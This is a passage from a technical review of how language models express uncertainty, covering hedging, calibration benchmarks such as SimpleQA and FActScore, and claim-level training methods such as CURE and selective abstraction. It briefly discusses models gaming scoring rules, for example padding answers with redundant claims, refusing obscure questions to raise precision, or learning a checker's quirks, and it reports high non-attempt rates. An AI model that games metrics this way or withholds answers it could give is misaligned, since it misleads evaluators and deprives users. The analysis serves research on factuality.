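The reader can learn that this particular name is doubtful only from the hedge. The disclaimer applies equally to her profession, which is almost certainly right, and the model could attach it to any answer. A vaguer claim is useful when it still has content, as "born in the 1920s" does. "A leading figure" could describe hundreds of people, and it is false if her adviser was obscure.

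The both-sides answer adds the claim that the sources disagree. If they don't, the answer misrepresents the model's uncertainty as a dispute between historians, even though it looks candid. "It was Professor A or Professor B, and I'm not sure which" avoids this problem and has a 0.80 chance of including the right name.

Doubt also has different causes, which call for different wording. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". If two chemists share a name, the first kind of reply lets the user say which one they meant, while "probably" would hide the ambiguity. Some hedges don't express doubt at all. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* explains that Lakoff considered category membership a matter of degree. A writer could therefore call a physicist "a sort of chemist" with complete confidence, but software that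 counts hedging words might record the phrase as uncertainty.

### A test for an informative hedge

Hedges are informative if a model uses them more often on claims it is more likely to get wrong. One can check this by comparing the error rate of hedged claims with that of unhedged claims.

Take three versions of the chemist's life. Each gives her profession, university, adviser and exact birth date, with the same probabilities as before (0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.05). They differ only in which claims have the word "probably":

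| Claims with a hedge | Hedged claims that are wrong | Other claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 42.5% | (none left) |
| Adviser and birth date | 72.5% | 12.5% |
| Profession and university | 12.5% | 72.5% |

All three versions have a factual precision of 57.5% and average 1.7 errors. Suppose the reader has time to look up two claims and starts with the hedged ones. In the second version, she would find 1.45 errors on average. In the first, she has to pick two claims at random and would find 0.85. In the third, she would find only 0.25, so its hedges are worse than none.

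As with measures of confidence, a model can pass this test across many answers and still fail it within a single answer, such as the chemist's biography.

The test above compares the model's wording with the truth. Yona and colleagues argue that the wording should instead match the model's own confidence, which they call faithful uncertainty. They think this is more achievable because the model computes its confidence, while the truth depends on the outside world. But under this standard, a model that names the same wrong adviser in every draft should name him without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to improvements in what models know. Readers get no warning about these mistakes, so faithful hedges are only as informative as the model's confidence.

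### Caution copied from text

Human writing contains plenty of hedges, but convention often determines where they go. Writers of medical leaflets use "may cause" for side effects that doctors have seen thousands of times. A pretrained model learns which kinds of text contain such words. It could write that the chemist "is thought to have studied" at a particular university because historians write that way, regardless of the probability it gives to that university.

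More often, the text a model learns from has no hedges to copy. Yona and colleagues say that pretrained models rarely express doubt because so much writing on the internet is authoritative in tone. When the text does include hedges, they express the writer's doubt rather than the model's.

Some recent measurements suggest that models may hedge because of the conventions of a subject's writing. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model score how sure each step of a reasoning model's text sounds, from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B sounded less sure on legal questions (0.624) than on graduate-level science questions (0.676), although it got 82% of the legal questions right and only 47% of the science ones. A small DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.666 on law and 0.741 on science. Legal writing is full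 of qualifications, and the models may have been imitating it. This explanation is better supported for QwQ, because two of the three measures of its internal confidence were higher on the legal questions. Two of the three were lower for the DeepSeek model, so its caution about law may have partly reflected real uncertainty.

### The answer a model falls back on

Developers can also include expressions of doubt in the example answers they use in post-training. Whether this teaches a model to express doubt in the right places depends on which questions have the hedged answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains why.

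Their starting point is close to Schulman's. A model that knows nothing about the subject of an example can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, L is the loss, and s_i is the answer or reward attached to example i. The question doesn't appear in the formula, so the blind guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. Suppose 100 training questions are about people the model knows nothing about, and the answer is "I don't know" for 70 of them and a name for the other 30. The best blind guess is to say "I don't know" 70% of the time and give a plausible name the other 30%. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this response in training and falls back on it whenever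 a user asks about something unfamiliar.

They tested it on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, by changing only the labels on unfamiliar training examples. In one experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on new questions drifted towards an even spread as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions all had B or C as the right answer, the resulting model drifted towards half B and half C. Nothing about the new questions favoured those letters, so the drift is hard to explain except as a learned default.

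The experiment on trivia questions is closer to the chemist's case. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers had the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They then compared three training sets:

| Labels in the training set | What the model did as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The right answer for every question | Gave more and more wrong answers |
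| "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions | Said "I don't know" more and more |
| Equally many "I don't know" labels, not tied to unfamiliarity | Said "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

The second and third models' training data contained "I don't know" equally often, but only the second model used it informatively. Training on many hedged answers therefore isn't enough to make hedging informative, because a model trained on randomly placed hedges learns to hedge at random.

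### Rewards for caution

Rewards produce defaults in the same way. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, took off 3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. With four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. If abstaining also loses 3 points, guessing is the better default, and the model trained with that penalty guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain.

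For biographies, they applied the same values to each fact, adding 2 for a true one and subtracting 3 for a false one. Adding a fact therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above 0.6, so the model should include the chemist's university but not her adviser. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so a reward model estimated the scores. Reward models also have defaults for unfamiliar statements. If most such statements in its training data are true, a reward model learns to score unfamiliar statements highly, including invented ones.

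The researchers compared two reward models to see how much this matters. The standard one learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, which knew many things that Llama 2 didn't. The other learned from Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it became suspicious of them. The shares of true facts in the assistants' answers were:

| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
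|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Examples, then standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Examples, then suspicious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two assistants trained with rewards gave about the same number of true facts, so the suspicious reward model mainly reduced the number of false ones. The assistant trained with it became less specific on unfamiliar subjects. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the assistant trained only on examples described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The one trained with the suspicious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets. They weren't films, but this is a much smaller error.

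### How far the fallback explanation goes

Later experiments support the main idea. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts labeled "I don't know", and it learned to abstain. The fallback also explains why only one of Becker and colleagues' three models refused often, since the other two had been trained on many full answers about unfamiliar subjects.

Commercial models seem to differ widely in how often they decline to answer by default. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the SimpleQA benchmark in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and tested eight models on it. Claude 3 Haiku got only 5.1% of the questions right and GPT-4o-mini only 8.6%, but Claude 3 Haiku didn't attempt 75.3% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. That gap is too large for a difference in knowledge to explain, but the developers haven't published the training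 data that would show whether labels on unfamiliar examples caused it.

The explanation has limits, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. It describes how a model answers entirely unfamiliar questions, but many real questions are partly familiar, such as the one about Karpathy's papers that Claude 3.5 Haiku got wrong. Kang and colleagues also trained each model for a single task, such as writing biographies, whereas a general assistant has to learn defaults for thousands of tasks at once. The fallback also doesn't explain the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found.

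Labels also go out of date. Yona and colleagues point out that example answers are fixed, while what the model knows changes during training. An answer of "I don't know" to a question the model can answer teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. An older example that hedges the chemist's birth date would do this if the model later learned the date from her obituary.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, get around part of this problem by starting from the model's own answers. They sample its answers to a question, add hedges, and train the model on the result, so that its wording reflects how much its answers vary. The method is meant to leave the answers themselves unchanged, and they report that it works on several models and sets of questions. But the model may have learned a shortcut that Yona and colleagues warn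 about, which is to hedge whenever a request mentions something rare, without using its own confidence. It would then hedge the chemist's profession as readily as her birth date.

### A hedge that costs nothing

Human raters and reward models tend to mark hedged answers down, but some automatic graders give hedged answers the same grade as confident ones. SimpleQA is an important case because many developers report scores on it. A language model grades the answers, using instructions that Wei and colleagues published. In the instructions' example about Barack Obama's children, an answer that names Malia and Sasha but adds "I'm not sure" is graded correct, while an answer that says one of them may be called James and advises confirming this with up-to-date information is graded incorrect.

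Applied to a question about the chemist's exact date of birth, the rules give these grades:

| Answer | Grade if the answer is true | Grade if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "14 March 1921" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "I think 14 March 1921, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "In the 1920s" | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "Either 14 March or 2 May 1921" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

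The first two rows are identical, so hedging doesn't change the score. A model could hedge all 4,326 answers, or none, and get the same result, so training on this score would not teach it which answers to hedge. If other parts of training penalize unhedged errors, the model can hedge everything without lowering its score. It can also drop every hedge if raters dislike them.

Giving only the decade, as in the third row, can never earn the point but can count as an error, so "I don't know" is always at least as good. In a similar example from the instructions, an answer with an admission of not knowing the children's names, but with their number given as three, is graded incorrect. These rules suit a test with short, exact answers, and they stop a model from collecting points by listing several candidates. But they would discourage the most sensible sentence in the chemist's biography.

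In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA test to 1,000 more reliable questions and improved the grader's instructions. Scores plotted by Yona and colleagues show that most leading models seldom decline to answer on this version.

### Comparing wording with confidence

To find out whether models hedge in the right places by default, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, needed numbers for both wording and confidence. For the wording, they used the probability a reader would give to the claim on the strength of the answer alone, and called this its decisiveness. A language model estimated it, and its estimates largely agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". For confidence, they had the model answer the question 20 more times and counted the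 share of answers that didn't contradict the first. The score for each claim is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If the chemist's biography states her profession and birth date without hedging, each with a decisiveness of 1, the profession claim scores 0.95 and the birth date claim scores 0.05. The claim about her adviser would score 1 if the wording made it sound 50% likely.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions, one of which included many obscure subjects. They averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which means a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers contradicted each other.

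Asking models to hedge exactly when they were unsure helped a little. On the obscure questions, Gemini Ultra's score rose from 0.54 to 0.70, and GPT-4's from 0.53 to 0.58. Adding four worked examples raised GPT-4's score further, to 0.63, but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. Telling models to answer less specifically when unsure had practically no effect on any model's score.

Even the 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score 0.75 by the same formula. Its wording would be off by only 0.25 on average. A model can therefore score higher by hedging more, without any skill at choosing which answers to hedge. To check for this, the study also plotted wording against confidence, and the relationship was weak for the best combinations of model and instruction. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge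 others that they kept changing.

### What hedging words mean in newer models

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. If one model always used "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.9, the word would mislead a new user, but an experienced one could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges this consistently. They asked the models to mark uncertainty with at most one hedge per sentence, on 11 sets of questions. They then computed each model's average confidence in the sentences containing each hedge, again based on how often repeated answers contradicted those sentences.

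| Model | Error on the same kind of question | Error on other kinds | Spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The first two columns show how far off a user would be if they learned what each hedge means from one set of questions and applied it to new ones. For GPT-5, the error more than doubles when the new questions are of a different kind. The last column shows the spread of the hedges' average confidence, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If GPT-5's hedges average 0.80, a spread of 0.16 puts most of them between about 0.67 and 0.93, which leaves little room for "probably" and "possibly" to mean different things.

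Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, but its hedges carry little information. They all go with nearly the same confidence, which makes them easy to translate into a confidence level.

For most of the models, hedges ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. Much of this agreement comes from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A small Qwen model was an exception, with a correlation of 0.77 before and 0.78 after. Users can therefore learn something from whether a claim has a hedge, but little from which hedge it is.

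The meaning of a hedge also varies with the difficulty of the questions. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a given hedge had a correlation of 0.63 with accuracy on the question set. "Likely" therefore reflects more confidence, on average, in an easy subject than in a hard one, and readers can't correct for this unless they know how hard the subject is for the model.

Gani and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and found that reasoning training by itself didn't bring wording closer to confidence. The models do sound less sure on harder tests, but their decisiveness falls much less than their accuracy. QwQ-32B got 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right and 11% of Humanity's Last Exam, while its decisiveness fell from 0.753 to 0.545. For the small DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 63% to 6% and decisiveness from 0.834 to 0.680.

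These figures describe the reasoning steps, and a model could hedge its final answer better than it hedges those steps. This may explain why two 2025 studies that Yona and colleagues cite found reasoning models better at expressing their confidence. The measures of confidence are also not very reliable. On the olympiad problems, Gani and colleagues' three methods gave the DeepSeek model average confidence scores of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.91.

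Better prompts help some models match their wording to their confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested many such prompts, and the most effective were those instructing a model to reflect on its own uncertainty. Some mismatch between wording and confidence remained, and most of the benefit disappeared when Gani and colleagues tried such prompts on reasoning models.

### What readers do with a hedge

Hedges can change how much people rely on an answer. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that expressing uncertainty in ordinary language can reduce over-reliance when people use a model to look for information. Liu and Cohan cite several more studies in which such wording helped people judge a model's credibility or made people and AI more accurate as a team. Hedges only help in these ways if they are informative. The chemist's third biography hedges on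 her profession and university, so its reader would rely less on the two claims that most deserved to be relied on.

An answer's length can counteract its hedges. According to Gani and colleagues, users routinely take a long reasoning trace as evidence of deliberation, competence and confidence. Users may therefore trust a longer answer more, even though it contains more doubtful claims.

If a biography makes forty claims and four are wrong, hedging every claim raises 36 false alarms and still leaves the reader with forty claims to check. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained would mark about seven claims, three of them wrong, and a reader could check that many. People may also take constant hedging for incompetence, an objection that Yona and colleagues consider. They reply that a long answer needs hedges only in particular places, such as on one date or one line of code, and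 that these needn't get in the reader's way.

A model can withhold doubtful claims instead of hedging them, but this can also remove many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value for factual questions. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. Hedging keeps those answers available but also keeps the wrong ones, so it is more suitable for a reader who can check the answers than for one who will copy the biography into a reference work.

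Some wrong answers need a statement of where they apply rather than a hedge. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many of the answers were accurate, but that some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A rule that holds in England but not in Scotland isn't uncertain, so the answer needs to name the country rather than add "probably".

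## Scoring and writing long answers claim by claim

One mark for a whole biography can't teach a model to keep the chemist's profession and drop her birth date. A separate score for each claim can, but the scoring rule then determines how much the model guesses. Suppose the model can state her profession (0.95), university (0.80), adviser (0.50) and exact birth date (0.05), and adds them in that order. Three simple rules give these expected scores:

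| Claims in the answer | True claims | Precision | True claims minus 0.6 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.95 | 95.0% | 0.35 |
| Profession, university | 1.75 | 87.5% | 0.55 |
| Profession, university, adviser | 2.25 | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| Profession, university, adviser, exact date | 2.30 | 57.5% | −0.10 |

If the score counts only true claims, the best answer states all four, because a wrong birth date doesn't lower the score. Stating only her profession is best for precision alone. If the score subtracts 0.6 for each claim stated, the best answer gives her profession and university.

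Under this rule, a true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6. Kang and colleagues used the same ratio for biographies, with 2 and 3 points, so the confidence threshold for each claim is again 0.6. The decade of her birth, at 0.90 confidence, adds 0.30 to the expected score, while the exact date subtracts 0.55. An answer with her profession, university and decade of birth has an expected score of 0.85, so the rule gives a model a reason to make a vaguer claim instead of leaving it out.

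Under this rule, a model can raise its score by adding redundant claims. "She was a scientist" and "She was born in the twentieth century" would each score almost 0.4 as extra claims, although "She was a chemist born in the 1920s" already implies both. A deduction per claim therefore needs a separate check that the claims are worth making.

### Scores from 2023 and 2024

*FActScore* introduced its precision score in 2023, using Wikipedia to check biographies. A model's score is its average precision over the people it agrees to write about. In the original tests, human checkers gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, 71.5%.

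Refusals don't count in this average. ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the requests, and if each refusal had counted as zero, its score would have been 50.0%. Its precision fell from about 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. If a model with the same precision were asked about equal numbers of people from each group, it could raise its score from 48% to 80% by refusing to write about anyone obscure. The score rewards refusals and short, safe answers. It also gives every claim the same weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the same assumption.

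LongFact, a 2024 set of questions that call for several paragraphs, has a score that also rewards detail. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as the harmonic mean of precision and a recall based on the answer length people prefer. Recall here is only a count, because nobody has a full list of the facts that a good answer to an open question should contain. If an answer has N claims, S of them supported, and K supported claims are enough for full recall, then

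- precision = S / N
- recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

While S is below K, the score simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. With K = 4, the best biography of the chemist includes her profession, university and adviser, and its expected score is 0.64. With K = 64, a value that LongFact uses, a four-claim biography is so far below the target that adding the birth date raises the expected score, even though the date has only a 0.05 chance of being right. The score rewards guessing until an answer reaches the target. After that, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim so far.

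The target can also change a model's score. In the results that *HalluLens* quotes, GPT-4 Turbo had a combined score of 95.0 with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64 because it stated fewer facts. The test also explicitly asks for detail. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows the same procedure with K = 100, adds an instruction to every question to give as many details and examples as possible.

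### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

A model trained on a score will learn to exploit its loopholes, which may do little harm when developers only report the score. Chen and colleagues found that training on precision alone can make answers much shorter, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty with no errors. Adding a reward for detail doesn't keep answers on topic. A model could score very well on both precision and detail by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

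Their reward has a term for each of the three qualities:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 supported claims earns about as much as going from 20 to 40. The judge is a language model that compares the new answer with one from the original model. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count, respectively.

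The researchers add 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. A single true claim scores 1/2 on the first term, and fifty true claims score 50/51. For the chemist, the first term is highest when the model states her profession and university, whereas ordinary precision would be highest if it stated her profession alone.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

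| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | (50%) |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the highest precision and the most supported claims scored lowest with the judge. Its answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model. It was not directly rewarded for detail but still made 23% more supported claims than the original.

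*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar mixture for long answers, combining factual rewards with a preference model's score, a format check and a penalty for excessive length.

### CURE and confidence for each claim

None of these rewards requires a model to report which of its claims are doubtful. CURE, the method that *Think Through Uncertainty* introduced in April 2026, does. A model trained with it answers a question in four steps:

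1. It reasons about the question and gives each fact it considers a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. It lists these facts as separate claims that make sense on their own, each with its confidence.
3. Software removes every claim below a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main tests.
4. A final prompt turns the remaining claims into an answer, with the confidence shown beside each claim.

One worked example of the format is about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The threshold removes the exact number and keeps the vaguer claim. Similarly, a model could list both the chemist's exact birth date and the decade, and the reader would see only the decade.

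The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. They started with sample answers in this format. An automatic checker looked up the claims, and a larger model adjusted the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. After training the model on these samples, they rewarded it for claims that were relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.

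The second stage trained only the confidences. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers chose the one whose confidences matched the facts worst. The larger model corrected those confidences but did not change the claims. Training then made the corrected version more probable than the original. Since both versions made the same claims, the model could learn only about confidence.

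The last stage trained accuracy, using the charge from the chemist's example:

reward = Σ (z_k − 0.6)

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is supported and 0 if it isn't. An answer that breaks the format or isn't relevant enough gets −1, which limits how much the model can gain by adding trivial claims. This stage trained the model only on the words of the claims, to avoid changing the confidences.

The researchers also tried training accuracy and confidence together by adding a Brier score for each claim to the reward. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. As training went on, most of the claims it made were true, so it could easily score well by giving high confidence to everything. This kind of training also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected how many claims were true and gave little signal about confidence.

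On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce hallucinations, the best joint version reached a precision of 83.9% and CURE reached 84.4%. AUROC differed more, at 0.62 for joint training and 0.67 for CURE. Separate training therefore mainly helps a model tell its true claims from its false ones.

On biographies, *Think Through Uncertainty* reports a precision of 45.7% for the original model, 47.1% for the method of Chen and colleagues and 65.9% for CURE. This looks like a huge lead over the rival method, but the 47.1% comes from the rival's own paper, where the same original model scored only 25.9%:

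| Method | Original model | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25.9% | 47.1% | 21.2 points |
| CURE | 45.7% | 65.9% | 20.2 points |

The two methods improved by about the same amount from their own teams' starting points. The figures are good evidence that CURE improves on the original model, but not that it beats the other method.

Most of CURE's gain on biographies came from the confidence stage, which raised precision from 49.2% to 64.7%. The accuracy stage added only 1.2 points. Better confidence scores probably helped because the software uses them to decide which claims to remove. Even so, CURE's final AUROC on biographies was 0.68, no better than the 0.69 from the original model's token probabilities.

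The researchers measured recall on FactRBench, which has a reference list of facts for each question, but not on the biographies. They describe CURE's recall on FactRBench as competitive with the original model's. Raising the charge from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered recall, as expected, because a true claim then earns nothing and a false one still loses a point. Without a recall figure for the biographies, it's hard to know how many true facts CURE left out to reach 65.9%.

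### Replacing weak claims with vaguer ones

CURE keeps a vaguer claim only if the model happened to list one. Selective abstraction, which Goren and colleagues introduced in February 2026, has the model produce vaguer versions and needs no extra training. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and rates its confidence in each. For each claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then rewrites the selected claims as continuous text.

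With a threshold of 0.85, the answer would give the chemist's birth date only as the 1920s (0.90), because 14 March 1921 (0.05) and 1921 (0.35) both fall below the threshold. Her university, at 0.80, would also fall below it and might become "a university in Germany", so the reader would lose a detail that was probably right.

The researchers measure this loss by comparing the total information in all the claims before and after editing, using the score that gives "born in London" 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. They checked the score on 500 claims against estimates from an AI annotator with web access. About half of the scores were within 0.05 of the annotator's estimates, but the average difference was 0.135, which is more than the 0.11 gap between the London and England claims. The score is therefore better for comparing methods over many claims than for judging one edit.

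As the threshold rises, both the error rate and the information retained tend to fall. Goren and colleagues plot one against the other and use the area under the curve to summarize the error rate across levels of retained information. Replacing weak claims instead of deleting them reduced this area by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on LongFact questions. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

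Much of the benefit seems to come from working on one claim at a time. Selective abstraction was only 7% to 8% better on average than having the model revise each weak claim freely, without a series of versions to choose from. For one of the five models, the two methods were practically equal on biographies. Telling a model to answer only as specifically as its certainty allows worked much worse. With the same amount of information retained, its error rate was about 12 points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

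Developers can also choose the threshold for a target error rate. They take sample questions, check the claims, and find the lowest threshold at which the method would give a correct version of each claim. To aim for 10% errors, they pick a threshold high enough for about 90% of the claims. Error rates were close to the targets on average, but control was weaker when the researchers set the threshold on LongFact questions and used it for biographies. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that claims are interchangeable, but errors about the same person often occur together.

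Editing can remove the wrong details. In one example, a model described the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 charity campaign, and 55% of its claims had no support. Editing with a 90% threshold reduced this to 35% and kept two-thirds of the information. But the edited text left out the $115 million that the campaign raised in eight weeks and kept a figure of $2.8 million "in the 2010s", which would badly mislead a reader about the campaign's size.

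In blind comparisons of 100 edited answers with the originals, a model judge preferred the edited answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, it preferred the original 12 times and the edited answer 3 times. GPT-5.2's original answers had far fewer errors, so editing often removed detail without fixing much. GPT-5.2 also showed the largest improvement over deletion, so a method can beat deletion and still be worse than leaving the answer alone.

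### Separating exploration from commitment

Editing an answer afterwards takes time. Calibration-aware generation, which *Only Say What You Know* introduced in May 2026, trains a model to choose what to include as it writes. The model can still explore doubtful facts in its reasoning, but its answer uses only the steps it labels reliable.

To build the training examples, the researchers had a model reason about a question and answer it. An automatic checker then searched for evidence on every claim in the reasoning. A step was labelled reliable if the share of its claims that had support reached a set threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer using only facts from reliable steps. The model learned to produce both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing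 new.

The trained models had these results on biographies:

| Model | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7%, 45.6% | 65.2%, 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8%, 48.4% | 64.4%, 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4%, 52.2% | 60.7%, 77.0% |

Precision rose by 11 to 15 points, while recall fell for one model and rose for the other two. The large rise in Llama's recall probably isn't due to the labels, because Llama first had to learn to reason before answering, and two rival training methods also brought its recall to between 76% and 79%. Those methods reached only about 44% precision, though, so the labels do seem to improve precision. Training models to refuse whole questions did much worse, because the models then also withheld facts they knew.

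The answers may have lost some detail that the recall figures don't show. These figures use the count-based formula, with K set to the median number of supported claims, so an answer with more than K supported claims can lose the excess without lowering its recall. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, but its average recall over five sets of questions fell by only one point. Some of the missing text was surely false or redundant, but this measure can't show how much was true.

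The best thresholds for calling a step reliable were around 0.4 to 0.5, lower than CURE's penalty of 0.6. The scoring formula helps explain this. While an answer is below the target K, a claim is worth adding if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. The trained models had combined scores of roughly 0.7. A developer who cared more about avoiding errors would choose a higher threshold.

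### What these methods cost

Selective abstraction is slow. On ten biographies, it increased the average time for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 109 to 281 seconds. With a threshold of 80%, the error rate fell from 81% to 64%, and the answers kept 76% of their information. Having the model reason for longer took 231 seconds and reduced the error rate by less than two percentage points. Calibration-aware generation does the extra work during training instead. It made three Qwen models 21% to 37% faster because their answers were shorter.

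A model writes many thousands of answers in training, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Human checking cost about $4 per biography in the original *FActScore* study, which is far too expensive at that scale. Chen and colleagues started with an automatic checker that took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, with 32 specialized processors used only for checking.

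Training can also teach a model its checker's mistakes. Because the checker counts true but undocumented claims as unsupported, the model can learn to leave out facts such as the name of the chemist's adviser. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may adapt to the quirks of its checker. They reduced this risk by using one version of the checker for training and another for testing, but no people checked the results. Goren and colleagues compared their checker with manual labels for 500 claims. When it marked a claim as supported, it was right 92% of the time, and it found 90% of the claims that had support.

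All the methods that filter or edit claims depend on the model's confidence. If the model is highly confident in a false claim, such as the wrong university in a biography, the claim passes every threshold. For gpt-oss-120b on biographies, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best measure based on token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues' method, which asks the model whether each claim is true and uses the probability of "True", had an AUROC of 0.35. This is worse than chance, so a developer who used that method would tend to remove true claims before false ones.

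The evidence on training comes from small models. CURE's tests used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model trained for calibration-aware generation had 14 billion. Larger models know more and make fewer errors, so they may have less to gain. The preference for GPT-5.2's unedited answers supports this possibility, but it comes from only 20 comparisons and a method that involves no training.

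### What search changes

Search can give the model the fact it lacks. *Only Say What You Know* tested models with and without retrieved documents, and these are the combined precision and recall scores on biographies:

| Model | Neither | Training only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 49.7 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 | 54.7 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 88.3 |

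Search improved the scores three to five times as much as training did. Training still helped when the models had documents, but by only 2 to 7 points. But the benefit of search depends on what a model doesn't already know. On FAVA, a set of more general questions, search raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 71.2 to 73.2, about as much as training did.

The people in the biography test all have Wikipedia pages, which makes them easier to look up than the chemist. Even so, PerplexityAI's precision in the *FActScore* study fell by half from the best-known people to the most obscure. It also copied irrelevant material from its search results. Of 30 sampled claims that checkers had marked as unsupported, 13 were each directly contradicted by a single sentence on Wikipedia, so PerplexityAI got these wrong even though it could have found the right information.

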